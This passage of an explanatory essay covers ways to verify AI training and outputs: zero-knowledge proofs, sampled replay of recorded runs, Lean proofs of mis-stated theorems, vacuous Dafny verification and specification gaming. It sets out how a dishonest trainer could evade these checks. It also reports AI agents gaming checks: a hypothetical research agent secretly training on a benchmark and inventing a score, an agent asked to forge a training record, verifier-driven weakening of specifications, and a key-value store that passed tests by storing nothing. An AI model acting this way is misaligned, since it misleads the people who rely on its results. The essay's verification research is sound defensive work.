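Proving that a model *ran* as declared takes less computation than proving how it was trained, because the proof covers only the forward pass. zkLLM reports a proving time of 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens. Attestable, a commercial system, now proves 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single GPU. A customer could use such a proof to check that a service hadn't secretly substituted a cheaper model. But Xia and colleagues note that a provider can keep the advertised architecture and number of parameters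 while choosing weights that make most of the computation redundant. The proof will still be valid, even though the model is in effect much smaller. So the customer needs a commitment to particular weights that somebody has already tested.

### Proofs about the finished model

Liang and colleagues leave the updates out altogether. Their system, zkLLMPoT, proves how well the finished model does on text that an auditor picks:

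1. The auditor chooses an objective and a range of acceptable values, and the trainer writes the evaluation as a circuit.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves that the objective has the value v.
5. The auditor checks the proof and checks that v is in the range.

The usual objective is the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that come next. As in Freivalds' test, the trainer has to commit before seeing the texts, since otherwise they could train the model on them. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on unseen text of the same kind from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could set a loss range that separates the models before and after that training.

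Proving would take an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using 512 tokens of text. Verification takes less than half a second. These totals come from timing the main operations separately on synthetic data with the same dimensions as real models. The trainer must also commit to the weights once per model, which would take roughly half an hour at 13 billion parameters.

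Proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted, because the proof doesn't cover the training process. Liang and colleagues compare their times with Kaizen's and describe zkLLMPoT as more efficient "as a training-outcome certificate". Because it certifies only the outcome, a company could copy a competitor's weights, or train on data it had promised not to use, and still pass the audit. Kaizen's proof, by contrast, ties the model to a particular dataset and procedure. zkLLMPoT may be enough for a buyer who cares only about performance on medical text, and it takes a fraction of the time, but it can't show a regulator which data went into the model.

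A possible compromise is to prove that the trained model is close to an optimum for the declared data, rather than proving every training iteration as earlier protocols did. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) propose such proofs in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*.

### Why rounding breaks the exact protocols

Rounding can make Freivalds' test reject a correct product. Suppose again that the machine keeps three significant digits. Let A be the single row (1, 1), and let B have rows (100, 0.4) and (0, 0.4). The product C is (100, 0.8), with no rounding needed. With r = (1, 1), the verifier computes Br, which rounds to (100, 0.4), and then A(Br), which rounds to 100. But Cr is 100.8, which rounds to 101, so the verifier rejects C even though the prover computed it correctly. Sum-check has the same problem, because it also relies on two ways of computing a sum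 giving identical results.

The usual remedy is to scale the numbers up, round them to integers and work in a finite field, where the order of additions doesn't affect the result. Nearly all the systems above do this. The proof then covers an integer version of the model, which behaves similarly but isn't what the GPU computed. That may be good enough for a single chatbot answer. It is a more serious problem for training, because small differences can build up over many updates, and the integer version's weights won't match those from an ordinary GPU run. To get a proof about the released weights, the trainer would have to train the model in integer arithmetic.

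In 2026, theorists offered another way out. Bitan and colleagues published a version of sum-check that tolerates small errors, and Das and colleagues extended it to whole circuits in November. The claim is no longer y = C(x) but

|y − C(x)| ≤ Δ,

where C(x) is the output that the circuit would give with exact arithmetic. There is also a smaller threshold, Δ₀. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within Δ₀ of the exact one, and it very probably rejects any output that is more than Δ away. If Δ₀ were 0.001 and Δ were 0.01, an output with an error of 0.0005 would pass and one with an error of 0.02 would almost certainly fail. The theorem promises nothing about an error of 0.005.

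Simply adding a tolerance to the old protocol would be unsafe, because with real numbers a false polynomial can differ from the true one at the verifier's random point by an amount too small to detect, and a cheating prover can shrink its error a little in every round. Das and colleagues choose the tolerance for each check by working backwards from the input, so that an error larger than Δ in the output remains detectable in every check down to the input. This requires extra precision, which grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth.

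Nobody has yet used these protocols to prove a real training run. Δ, the error the verifier allows at each update, would be hard to choose. A dishonest trainer could use that allowance to push the weights slightly in the same direction every time. Over 100,000 updates, the pushes could add up to 100,000Δ, even before counting their effect on later updates. If the verifier instead applied one tolerance to the whole run, ordinary rounding might make an honest trainer exceed it.

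Peigné and colleagues would include the rounding in the proof. A GPU stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. All three are integers, so a proof system can check that the chip multiplied, added and rounded correctly. This takes about 90 constraints (elementary equations in the proof) for each multiplication and addition. Fully checking one large matrix product in a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, which is more than current proof systems can handle.

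The auditor therefore checks only a sample of the computation. During training, the trainer publishes hashes of six arrays of numbers per layer at every update and keeps recent copies of the weights. When the auditor picks an update, the trainer reruns it and proves that randomly chosen entries are correct and match the published hashes. If an error affects 1 percent of a matrix's entries, the chance that a sample of 4,605 entries misses it is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If an error affects only one entry in 10,000, the same sample misses it 63 percent of the time.

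The trainer produces all the hashes and could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. Peigné and colleagues therefore want auditors to install devices that record traffic between the machines, so that the proof also has to match data the trainer doesn't control. The devices wouldn't record traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 percent overhead to training a model with 405 billion parameters. They report that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at a factor of about 500,000. Much of the difference comes from sampling, and the 2 to 10 percent doesn't include making the proofs. Based on Peigné and colleagues' figures, proving one sampled update would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. That may be practical for a few updates,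 but it couldn't be done for a whole run.

### Recording a run and replaying a sample

In the other family of methods, the trainer keeps a record of the run and a verifier repeats randomly chosen parts of it, without needing a proof of the arithmetic. In proof-of-learning, a version that Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer saves intermediate copies of the model so that the verifier can repeat the training between them. Liu and Sharma consider this impractical for large models because the trainer has to save and send so many weights.

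Their own method, from September 2026, mostly replaces saved weights with short fingerprints. A recording program runs alongside the training:

1. Before training, it records a hash of the initial weights and optimizer state, and a hash of the compiled update function. It also measures the function's size, because a trainer could otherwise hide training data in the code.
2. At each update, it records hashes of the batch, and fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after.
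3. It computes a random number from those entries and the previous record to decide whether to check the update. In the experiments it checked about 1 percent of updates.
4. If it checks an update, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared function on the declared batch, and compares the results with the recorded ones. The comparison covers the weights' fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
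5. It signs the record, together with a hash of the previous record, using a key that it never uses again.

The last step links the records into a chain, so altering an old one would break the links after it. The trainer can't limit its cheating to unchecked updates, because the random choice of which updates to check comes only after the fingerprints are in the record. A verifier later reads through the chain to check that each update begins where the previous one ended and that the released model matches a fingerprint in the chain. It can do this on one processor core without storing the whole record.

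The program fingerprints the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix of random numbers and hashing the result. If the narrow matrix had just one column, with no zeros, changing a single weight would always change the product, so a cheat would have to alter at least two weights in the same row and make their effects cancel. With l columns, the cheat would have to alter at least l + 1 weights in the same row. The fingerprint is quick enough to compute at every update, and evading it requires spreading the change over several weights, which makes the comparison of single weights more likely to detect it.

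For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, training took at most 19 percent longer than usual and used at most 11 percent more memory. Liu and Sharma then replaced, added and removed training text without declaring it. Checking 1 percent of updates almost always caught these changes when they involved as much text as earlier research had found was enough to poison a model. An older statistical method, which looks for signs that the model has memorised its declared data, couldn't reliably detect additions. Liu and Sharma also searched for ways to alter the weights of a finished model with 100 million parameters without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint exposed every attempt.

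The probability of escape is easy to work out if each replay exposes any false update it covers. With a 1 percent chance of replay, the chance that k false updates all escape is

0.99ᵏ.

If 1 percent of updates are replayed, the chance that every false update escapes detection is 99 percent for a single false update, about 37 percent for 100, 0.7 percent for 500 and 0.004 percent for 1,000. The experiments spread the undeclared text evenly over the run, which makes it easiest for the replay to catch. A trainer who packed it into ten updates would escape about 90 percent of the time. Whether ten updates are enough to do harm depends on the trainer's aim, but a small benchmark might fit into one or two large batches. Replaying 10 percent of updates would reduce the chance of missing all ten to 35 percent, but would also increase the overhead.

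The guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is weaker in the worst case, where a trainer leaves the optimizer state correct and changes the weights in a way that the fingerprint doesn't detect. A replay then exposes the change only if the one weight it compares was altered. If the trainer alters a million weights out of 2 billion, the chance of exposure is 1 in 2,000 per replay, and so 1 in 200,000 per update. The failed attempts on the 100-million-parameter model suggest that it is hard to find such a change that doesn't damage the model, but they don't prove that none exists.

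A trainer could also cheat by repeating a run until it passes verification. A run with 100 false updates would pass about one time in three, so the verifier has to register every attempt in advance and count an abandoned run as a failure.

The recording program runs on the trainer's own machine. The theory allows for a cryptographic proof that this program behaved correctly, but the fast version, which has the 19 percent overhead, relies instead on scrambling the program's code and keys to hide them. Liu and Sharma's most important assumption is that the trainer can't forge, extract or modify the scrambled part. They tested this by giving the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asking it to produce a false record. The agent tried for eight hours and failed. That is a fairly weak test, and they acknowledge that the software hasn't had a full professional security audit. Although the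 paper's subtitle is "trusting the training without trusting the trainer", in the fast version the verifier still has to trust a program that the trainer has every opportunity to attack.

### What this is good for, and how far it has got

These methods would catch much of the cheating that the imaginary AI research agent could have hidden in its report. If the agent had secretly trained on the benchmark's questions, they would appear in the recorded batches. If it had left them out of the record, the recording program would find a mismatch when it replayed one of those updates. The search for known text matches exact sequences of tokens, so it could miss a paraphrase. If the agent had tested a different model from the one it released, the fingerprints would differ. If it had invented the score of 91, it couldn't prove that the committed model earned that score. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard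 wouldn't catch an invented score, though, because it records a model's answers but doesn't check how the trainer scored them.

Proof of training would be useful now. Liu and Sharma report that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 60,000 submissions this year, far more than anyone could reproduce by retraining the models. Their system's overhead is already low enough for academic projects with models of a few billion parameters.

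Llama 3.1 405B has 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in Liu and Sharma's experiments, and Meta trained it on 16,384 GPUs, while Liu and Sharma used two. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept for runs of that size would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is the backward pass. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in the GPU's own arithmetic, even for a language model with a million parameters. Many leading models also depend on at least one of three things the design doesn't yet cover: reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only some of a model's weights for each token.

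At this scale, even an honest trainer's run would sometimes fail an exact check, because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. Peigné and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. An auditor would need a way to distinguish these errors from deliberate changes that a trainer blamed on the hardware.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that inspectors rerun random samples of recorded work on computers with no outside connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option "if and when they mature". Secure hardware that certifies which programs it runs is fast, but it requires trust in the manufacturer. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that such hardware can show that a program fetched a weather report from a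 particular website, but not that the report is correct.

The table gives the claim that each system supports when its check succeeds.

| System | What a successful check establishes | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | The committed weights result from the declared gradient-descent updates on the committed data, in integer arithmetic. | 10.1 million parameters |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA update followed the declared rule on the committed weights and data, in integer arithmetic. | 13 billion |
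| Akgül and colleagues | The released model results from a public starting model, the declared fine-tuning program and the committed data, in integer arithmetic. | Not reported |
| zkLLM | The committed model produces this output from this input, in integer arithmetic. | 13 billion |
| zkLLMPoT | An integer version of the committed model has loss v on texts that the auditor chose after the commitment. | 13 billion (estimated from separate operations) |
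| Training Witnesses | An unbroken record leads from the declared start to this model, and every replayed update passed its comparison, provided that nobody tampered with the recording program. | 2.02 billion |
| Peigné and colleagues | In each sampled update, the sampled numbers match the declared operations in the GPU's own arithmetic, and match the recorded network traffic where the auditor checks it. | None yet; designed for 405 billion |
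| Das and colleagues | The claimed output is within Δ of the circuit's exact output. | None; a theoretical result |

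## Machine-checked proofs of the wrong statement

All of these systems check a training run against a written description, and the description can be wrong. Formal proof is the field where people have measured how often this happens. A formal statement is written in a language whose proofs a computer can check, so both the claim and the check are completely explicit. In 2026 AI systems began writing millions of lines of formal proofs, and mathematicians and programmers started comparing what the proofs established with what readers thought they established.

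Most of the mathematics is in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years. Nobody will read 13 million lines, but trusting the result doesn't require it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that one has to trust only the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. One also has to know what the result says, which can be harder than it sounds.

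### Fermat and the number zero

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a Lean version that looks right:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement anyway because it is well-formed.

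This slip would soon be noticed, since no proof of the statement could pass the kernel. An AI asked to settle the statement might even return a valid proof that it is false. A slip that makes the statement weaker than the theorem is more dangerous. Suppose the formal statement covered only exponents divisible by 3, a case that mathematicians settled long before Andrew Wiles proved the whole theorem. A proof would be much easier to find, and the kernel would accept it.

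Buzzard discusses how to interpret the claim that a theorem is correct because it was checked in Lean. One of his examples is the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Lean code accompanies 290 of the results, but for about 38 of those, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that it released the papers before some formalisations were finished. These mismatches are not errors in the mathematics, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" and looked no further would wrongly believe that the kernel had checked the main theorem.

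In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that people treated these problems as solved on the day of release. He believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

For many theorems, a Lean expert can compare the two statements in a minute. It takes far longer when the statement uses concepts that Lean's trusted library, Mathlib, doesn't yet define. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of finite groups. The definitions in its statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list,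 and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those.

Buzzard writes that the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. The proof rules out mistakes that would make the statement false. If the library had defined the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if the definition of "simple" were too strict, or an entry on the list too permissive, the theorem would be weaker than the real one and still provable.

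Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists four questions that Buzzard suggests asking about any Lean code before believing the claims made for it: whether the code states what the text states, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the declared axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it. The site's owners then checked 26 of their own Lean files against these questions. Six kernels accepted every file, yet thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. This is one small website, so the rate doesn't carry over to research mathematics, but the result shows that code can pass the kernel checks without proving what the text claims. To show the same thing, Sonny built seven tiny files in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven rely on misleading definitions or types. These three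 pass every kernel, and only a person who reads the definitions will catch them.

### When the checker is at fault

A checker can also accept a bad proof of the right statement. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another language.

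In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, De Moura (2026) traces the bug to how Lean's kernel unpacked certain nested data types. The kernel dropped any parameters that a type's definition never used, so it never checked them. An invalid expression in that position could lead to a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Nanoda did check that position, but an unrelated bug caused a week-old version to accept the same expression. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logical theory. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July.

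Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was doubtful about second checkers and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialised in security had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that a second checker, nanoda, had caught all of them. These mistakes were found in a deliberate search, so Paulson can still say that no second checker has protected anyone from a false theorem in ordinary use, but his general doubt looks too strong.

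Lean has since acquired a checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. It assumes that the set theory is consistent and relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. It doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, but a Rust version reduces the risk from compiler bugs, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in two compilers. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

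Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows that a fault in how Lean cuts up strings of text can make it display check marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long.

Engineers can reduce all these risks by fixing bugs and adding checkers. Those measures would not catch a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only exponents divisible by 3, because every correct kernel would accept its proof.

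### Programs verified against very little

Software gives better numbers, because people can run the programs to see whether they work. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can attach a postcondition to code, such as "the result is at least as large as every number in the list", and the verifier tries to prove that it holds for every possible input. Without a postcondition, the verifier still checks more basic properties, such as whether the program always finishes.

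In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for three sets of simple coding problems, using a method and an example prompt from Li and colleagues (2025). They recorded whether the verifier accepted each program, whether the program had any postcondition, and whether a postcondition referred to something defined in a separate specification.

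| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs tied to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

A headline of "99.1 percent verified" would be true, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from it about whether the programs did their jobs. Of the 1,640 programs, 1,625 were accepted, but only 1,270 passed the stricter version of HumanEval's tests. So at least 355 of the accepted programs, more than a fifth, gave a wrong answer on at least one test.

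The 1.9 percent figure is harder to interpret than the 99.1 percent figure. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a proof isn't necessarily empty just because it isn't tied to a separate specification. A postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result equals twice x", fails their test even though it specifies exactly what the program should do, while a named condition that is always true would pass. They also point out that the example in the prompt has no postcondition. It puts its test cases in statements that Dafny assumes while proving and checks only when the program runs, and the model copied this format. They consider the format a plausible explanation for the gap, but they didn't test this by varying it. The gap is therefore poor evidence about what models would write if asked for full specifications. The experiment does show that a verifier can accept nearly 100 percent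 of programs when there is hardly anything to verify.

For the other half of the paper they used VCG, their own system, which rejects any component not tied to a separate specification. That specification can still be too weak. In their example, the task is to return the largest number in a list. The condition in the specification is named "MaxCorrect", but it requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets this condition, and the proof that it does is valid.

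VCG translated its verified programs into Rust and ran them on hidden tests. On one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) failed, and on a harder set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) did. Some of these failures may come from the translation or faulty tests rather than from specification errors, but a finite set of tests also misses some wrong programs.

Passing the tests doesn't show that the specification was good either. On the harder set, 1,316 programs were both verified and right on every hidden test. Vempaty and colleagues ran the benchmark's full set of checks on them, which includes turning the postcondition into a small program and testing whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Of the 1,316, 535 (41 percent) passed every check. Most of the others apparently had a working program and a valid proof but a specification that didn't fully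 define the task. If someone later changes such a program and relies on the verifier to catch mistakes, it may miss them.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Specifications can go wrong in translation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that an AI system that translates ordinary language into formal language without ever changing the meaning would have to solve problems "harder than any computational problem".

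Bastounis and colleagues' most detailed example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The proof came as a written paper with a Lean version. At one point the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the Lean code prove different bounds on a pressure term by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. They object that the kernel checked a different argument, so the check doesn't show that the proof people will read is correct.

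The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a proof of this that wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². If success is measured only by whether Lean accepts the result, a system that silently repairs or replaces the argument it was given counts as successful.

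The hardness theorem concerns a different problem. A textbook might define N as the smallest n for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, set r = 1/(N + 1), and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if N exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then N does not exist and r is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues require a faithful translator to translate the passage if N exists and to refuse if it does not.

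No program can always tell which case holds. The question has the form "is there an n such that, for all x, the equation fails?" Alan Turing showed that no program can always answer the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. With nine or more unknowns, the question about the equation is harder still. Even a machine that could answer every halting question would sometimes get it wrong. Adding further layers of "for all" and "there is" to the definition of N produces harder and harder versions without end. A translator that has to deal with every version faces a problem above every level of this hierarchy, which is precisely what "harder than any computational problem" means.

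Checking with Lean doesn't remove the difficulty. For example, the equation x + y = n always has a solution (x = n, y = 0), so N doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark about (r + 1)² without anyone noticing that the original was meaningless.

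The mathematics is sound, but it shows less than the slogan suggests, because it applies only to a translator that must always give an answer and never be wrong. As Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge, it does not apply to a translator that may say "I can't tell". A translator could also write the assumption into the statement: "there is a smallest such n, and the number r that it defines satisfies the following". Lean will accept this as a statement whether or not it is true, and somebody then has to prove that n exists. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that this changes the meaning, because the textbook took N's existence for granted and never asserted it. The meaning may have changed, but a reader who wants to know whether the passage is true has to find out whether N exists under either wording, and the textbook's author would find that just as hard.

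The argument also gives no reason to doubt that checked theorems are true. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), the one scholarly reply so far, accepts the hardness result as a limit and distinguishes two tasks. Establishing that a theorem is true requires matching the formal statement with the intended one. Matching the written argument with the formal proof is "a substantially harder obligation", and it matters to people who want to learn from the argument or reuse a step. For example, Lean did not check the bound with m + 4 derivatives, so a mathematician who borrowed it because "Lean checked the paper" would be relying on an unchecked result.

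Practical experience is more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the translations. One looked at a book for which Meta had counted 56 percent of the target statements as formalised, and couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

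### Circuits that accept too much

Proof systems for computation have the same weakness. A SNARK circuit is in effect a list of equations, and the proof shows that the prover knows values that satisfy all of them. Suppose a programmer wants a circuit for the remainder of 17 divided by 5. The program finds the quotient q = 3 and the remainder r = 2, and the programmer writes the equation

17 = 5q + r.

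An honest prover runs the program and gets 2, but a dishonest one can skip the program and pick any values that fit, such as q = 2 and r = 7, or q = 0 and r = 17. The circuit must also require that r be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Smith's factoring program, which returned 1 and 14, lacked a condition too, but the circuit's omission is harder to spot because every test with the honest program gives the right answer.

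Engineers call such a circuit under-constrained. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos et al., 2024) reviewed 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems and found that missing constraints caused most of the faults in circuits. In these cases the cryptography worked, but the circuit, which was the specification, accepted more than its author intended. In the attack on Fiat–Shamir, by contrast, the verifier accepted a claim that was false even for the circuit as written.

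Proofs of training can have this fault because they represent fractions as scaled-up integers. Multiplying two of these integers applies the scale factor twice, so the circuit has to divide and round the result. If the circuit did not constrain the remainder, a trainer could choose the rounded values, and through them the final weights, and still produce a valid proof that the weights came from the declared data.

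### Where the specification was easy

Formal verification works much better when everyone already agrees on the property to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds random inputs to software to see whether it breaks.

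EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, at each of 239 places where the testers feed in data, the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but the property can be stated in one sentence. It is the same for a font library as for a video decoder, and hardly anyone would dispute that a program should have it. Testers had already chosen the entry points, so nobody had to work out what each library was for.

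This success for proof is a counterexample to the claim that specifications are always the hard part. The proofs cover every input up to the size limit, whereas random testing can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. They hold for a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so Smith's gap between model and world remains, though it is narrow.

The guarantee is also narrow, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks later, addresses the bugs that such proofs don't cover. In a logic bug, software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave, usually without crashing. For example, a payment system might let a customer claim the same refund twice. Someone would have to write down the rules for each library before proving that it has no such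 bugs.

### When one AI writes the program, the specification and the proof

Traditionally, different people often wrote the specification and the program. If one of them misread the task, the program probably would not match the specification, and the proof would fail. When one model writes both, the same misreading can end up in both, and the proof succeeds. VCG divides the work among seven agents, with separate ones for specifications, programs and proofs, but all seven run on Claude Opus 4.7.

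A system that keeps revising until the verifier accepts can also finish by weakening the specification. Breitner has never seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, and he regards that danger as theoretical so far. But a specification can be weak without a bug in Lean or any intent to cheat. "MaxCorrect" could easily be the result of haste, and a verifier would treat it the same way if it were deliberate.

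The most reliable remedy is for a person to read the specification, including every definition it depends on. This is less work than reading the proof, often by a factor of thousands, and proving facts about a whole system can shrink the specification further. But 5,600 lines of definitions are still a lot for experts to read, and AI systems are producing specifications faster than experts can read them.

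Testing the specification on cases with known answers can back up much of the reading. Trying the numbers from 0 to 10 in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem exposes the mistake at once, and the list 5, 3, 7 with the answer 0 exposes the one in "MaxCorrect". *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) combines language models with automated testing of this kind. One obstacle it reports is that some sentences have no single correct formal version, in which case somebody has to ask what the author wanted.

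Tests on examples would not catch the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers only exponents divisible by 3, because it is true in every case it covers. A better check for weak statements is to try to prove consequences that the intended statement should have. For example, the case n = 5 should follow from the formal theorem in one line, but an attempt to deduce it would fail. For the classification of finite simple groups, someone could prove in Lean that the group the library calls the Monster has the right number of elements. An AI system can do this work as well as a person can, as long as the list of expected consequences doesn't come from the model that wrote the definitions.

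## When the objective is followed exactly but is the wrong one

In a training run, the counterpart of a theorem's formal statement is the objective, the number that training tries to raise or lower. It may be a count of passed tests, a measure of how closely the model imitates example text, or a score from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. With the objective written separately as R, a proof of training establishes that

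M = C(R, D, s),

where C is the rest of the code, D the data and s the seed. Suppose a trainer could prove this equation perfectly and for free. The proof would still miss three kinds of failure. R might reward something other than what people wanted. R might be right about every training case while the model learns a different goal that happens to agree with it there. Or R might leave so much open that the seed decides how the model behaves on new cases.

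### A database that stored no data

Engineers at UC Berkeley encountered this problem when an AI agent sped up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Shu Liu and colleagues reported the case earlier in 2026, and Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. The agent's version had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its test values from a seed by a predictable rule, so the new program kept the seed and recalculated each value on request. It would have returned the wrong value for real data, such as a customer's saved address.

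In specification gaming, an optimiser satisfies the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Many people also call this reward hacking, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps that term for models that learn to exploit a faulty reward during training, and uses "specification gaming" for models that exploit a flaw in a task someone gives them later. An investigator could use a proof of training to find out which reward the trainer used, but the proof would not cover a badly worded task that a user enters after training.

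Krentsel and colleagues trace the database failure to two omissions. The first, which they call a requirement gap, is that nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. They admit that it hadn't occurred to them to say so. The second, which they call a model gap, is that the test values were predictable, unlike the values in real use. ("Model" here means the assumed operating conditions.) Unpredictable values would have exposed this particular shortcut, but the requirement would still have been missing. A store that deleted everything after a week might have passed a test that lasted an hour.

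Realistic tests don't always help. In another case from Krentsel and colleagues, an optimiser meant to balance the load among the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model improved its score by sending some experts no traffic. Their explanation doesn't require a model gap, because the score didn't measure whether every expert was in use.

Optimisers can't exploit a requirement that is fully stated and enforced by a proof. In lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, AI agents also tried to make existing code faster, but each change had to preserve a proof that compressing and then decompressing any file returns the original. An agent that tried the database trick here would have broken the proof. Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that the resulting program compressed 212 megabytes of test files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for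 a Rust version, although some other libraries were faster still.

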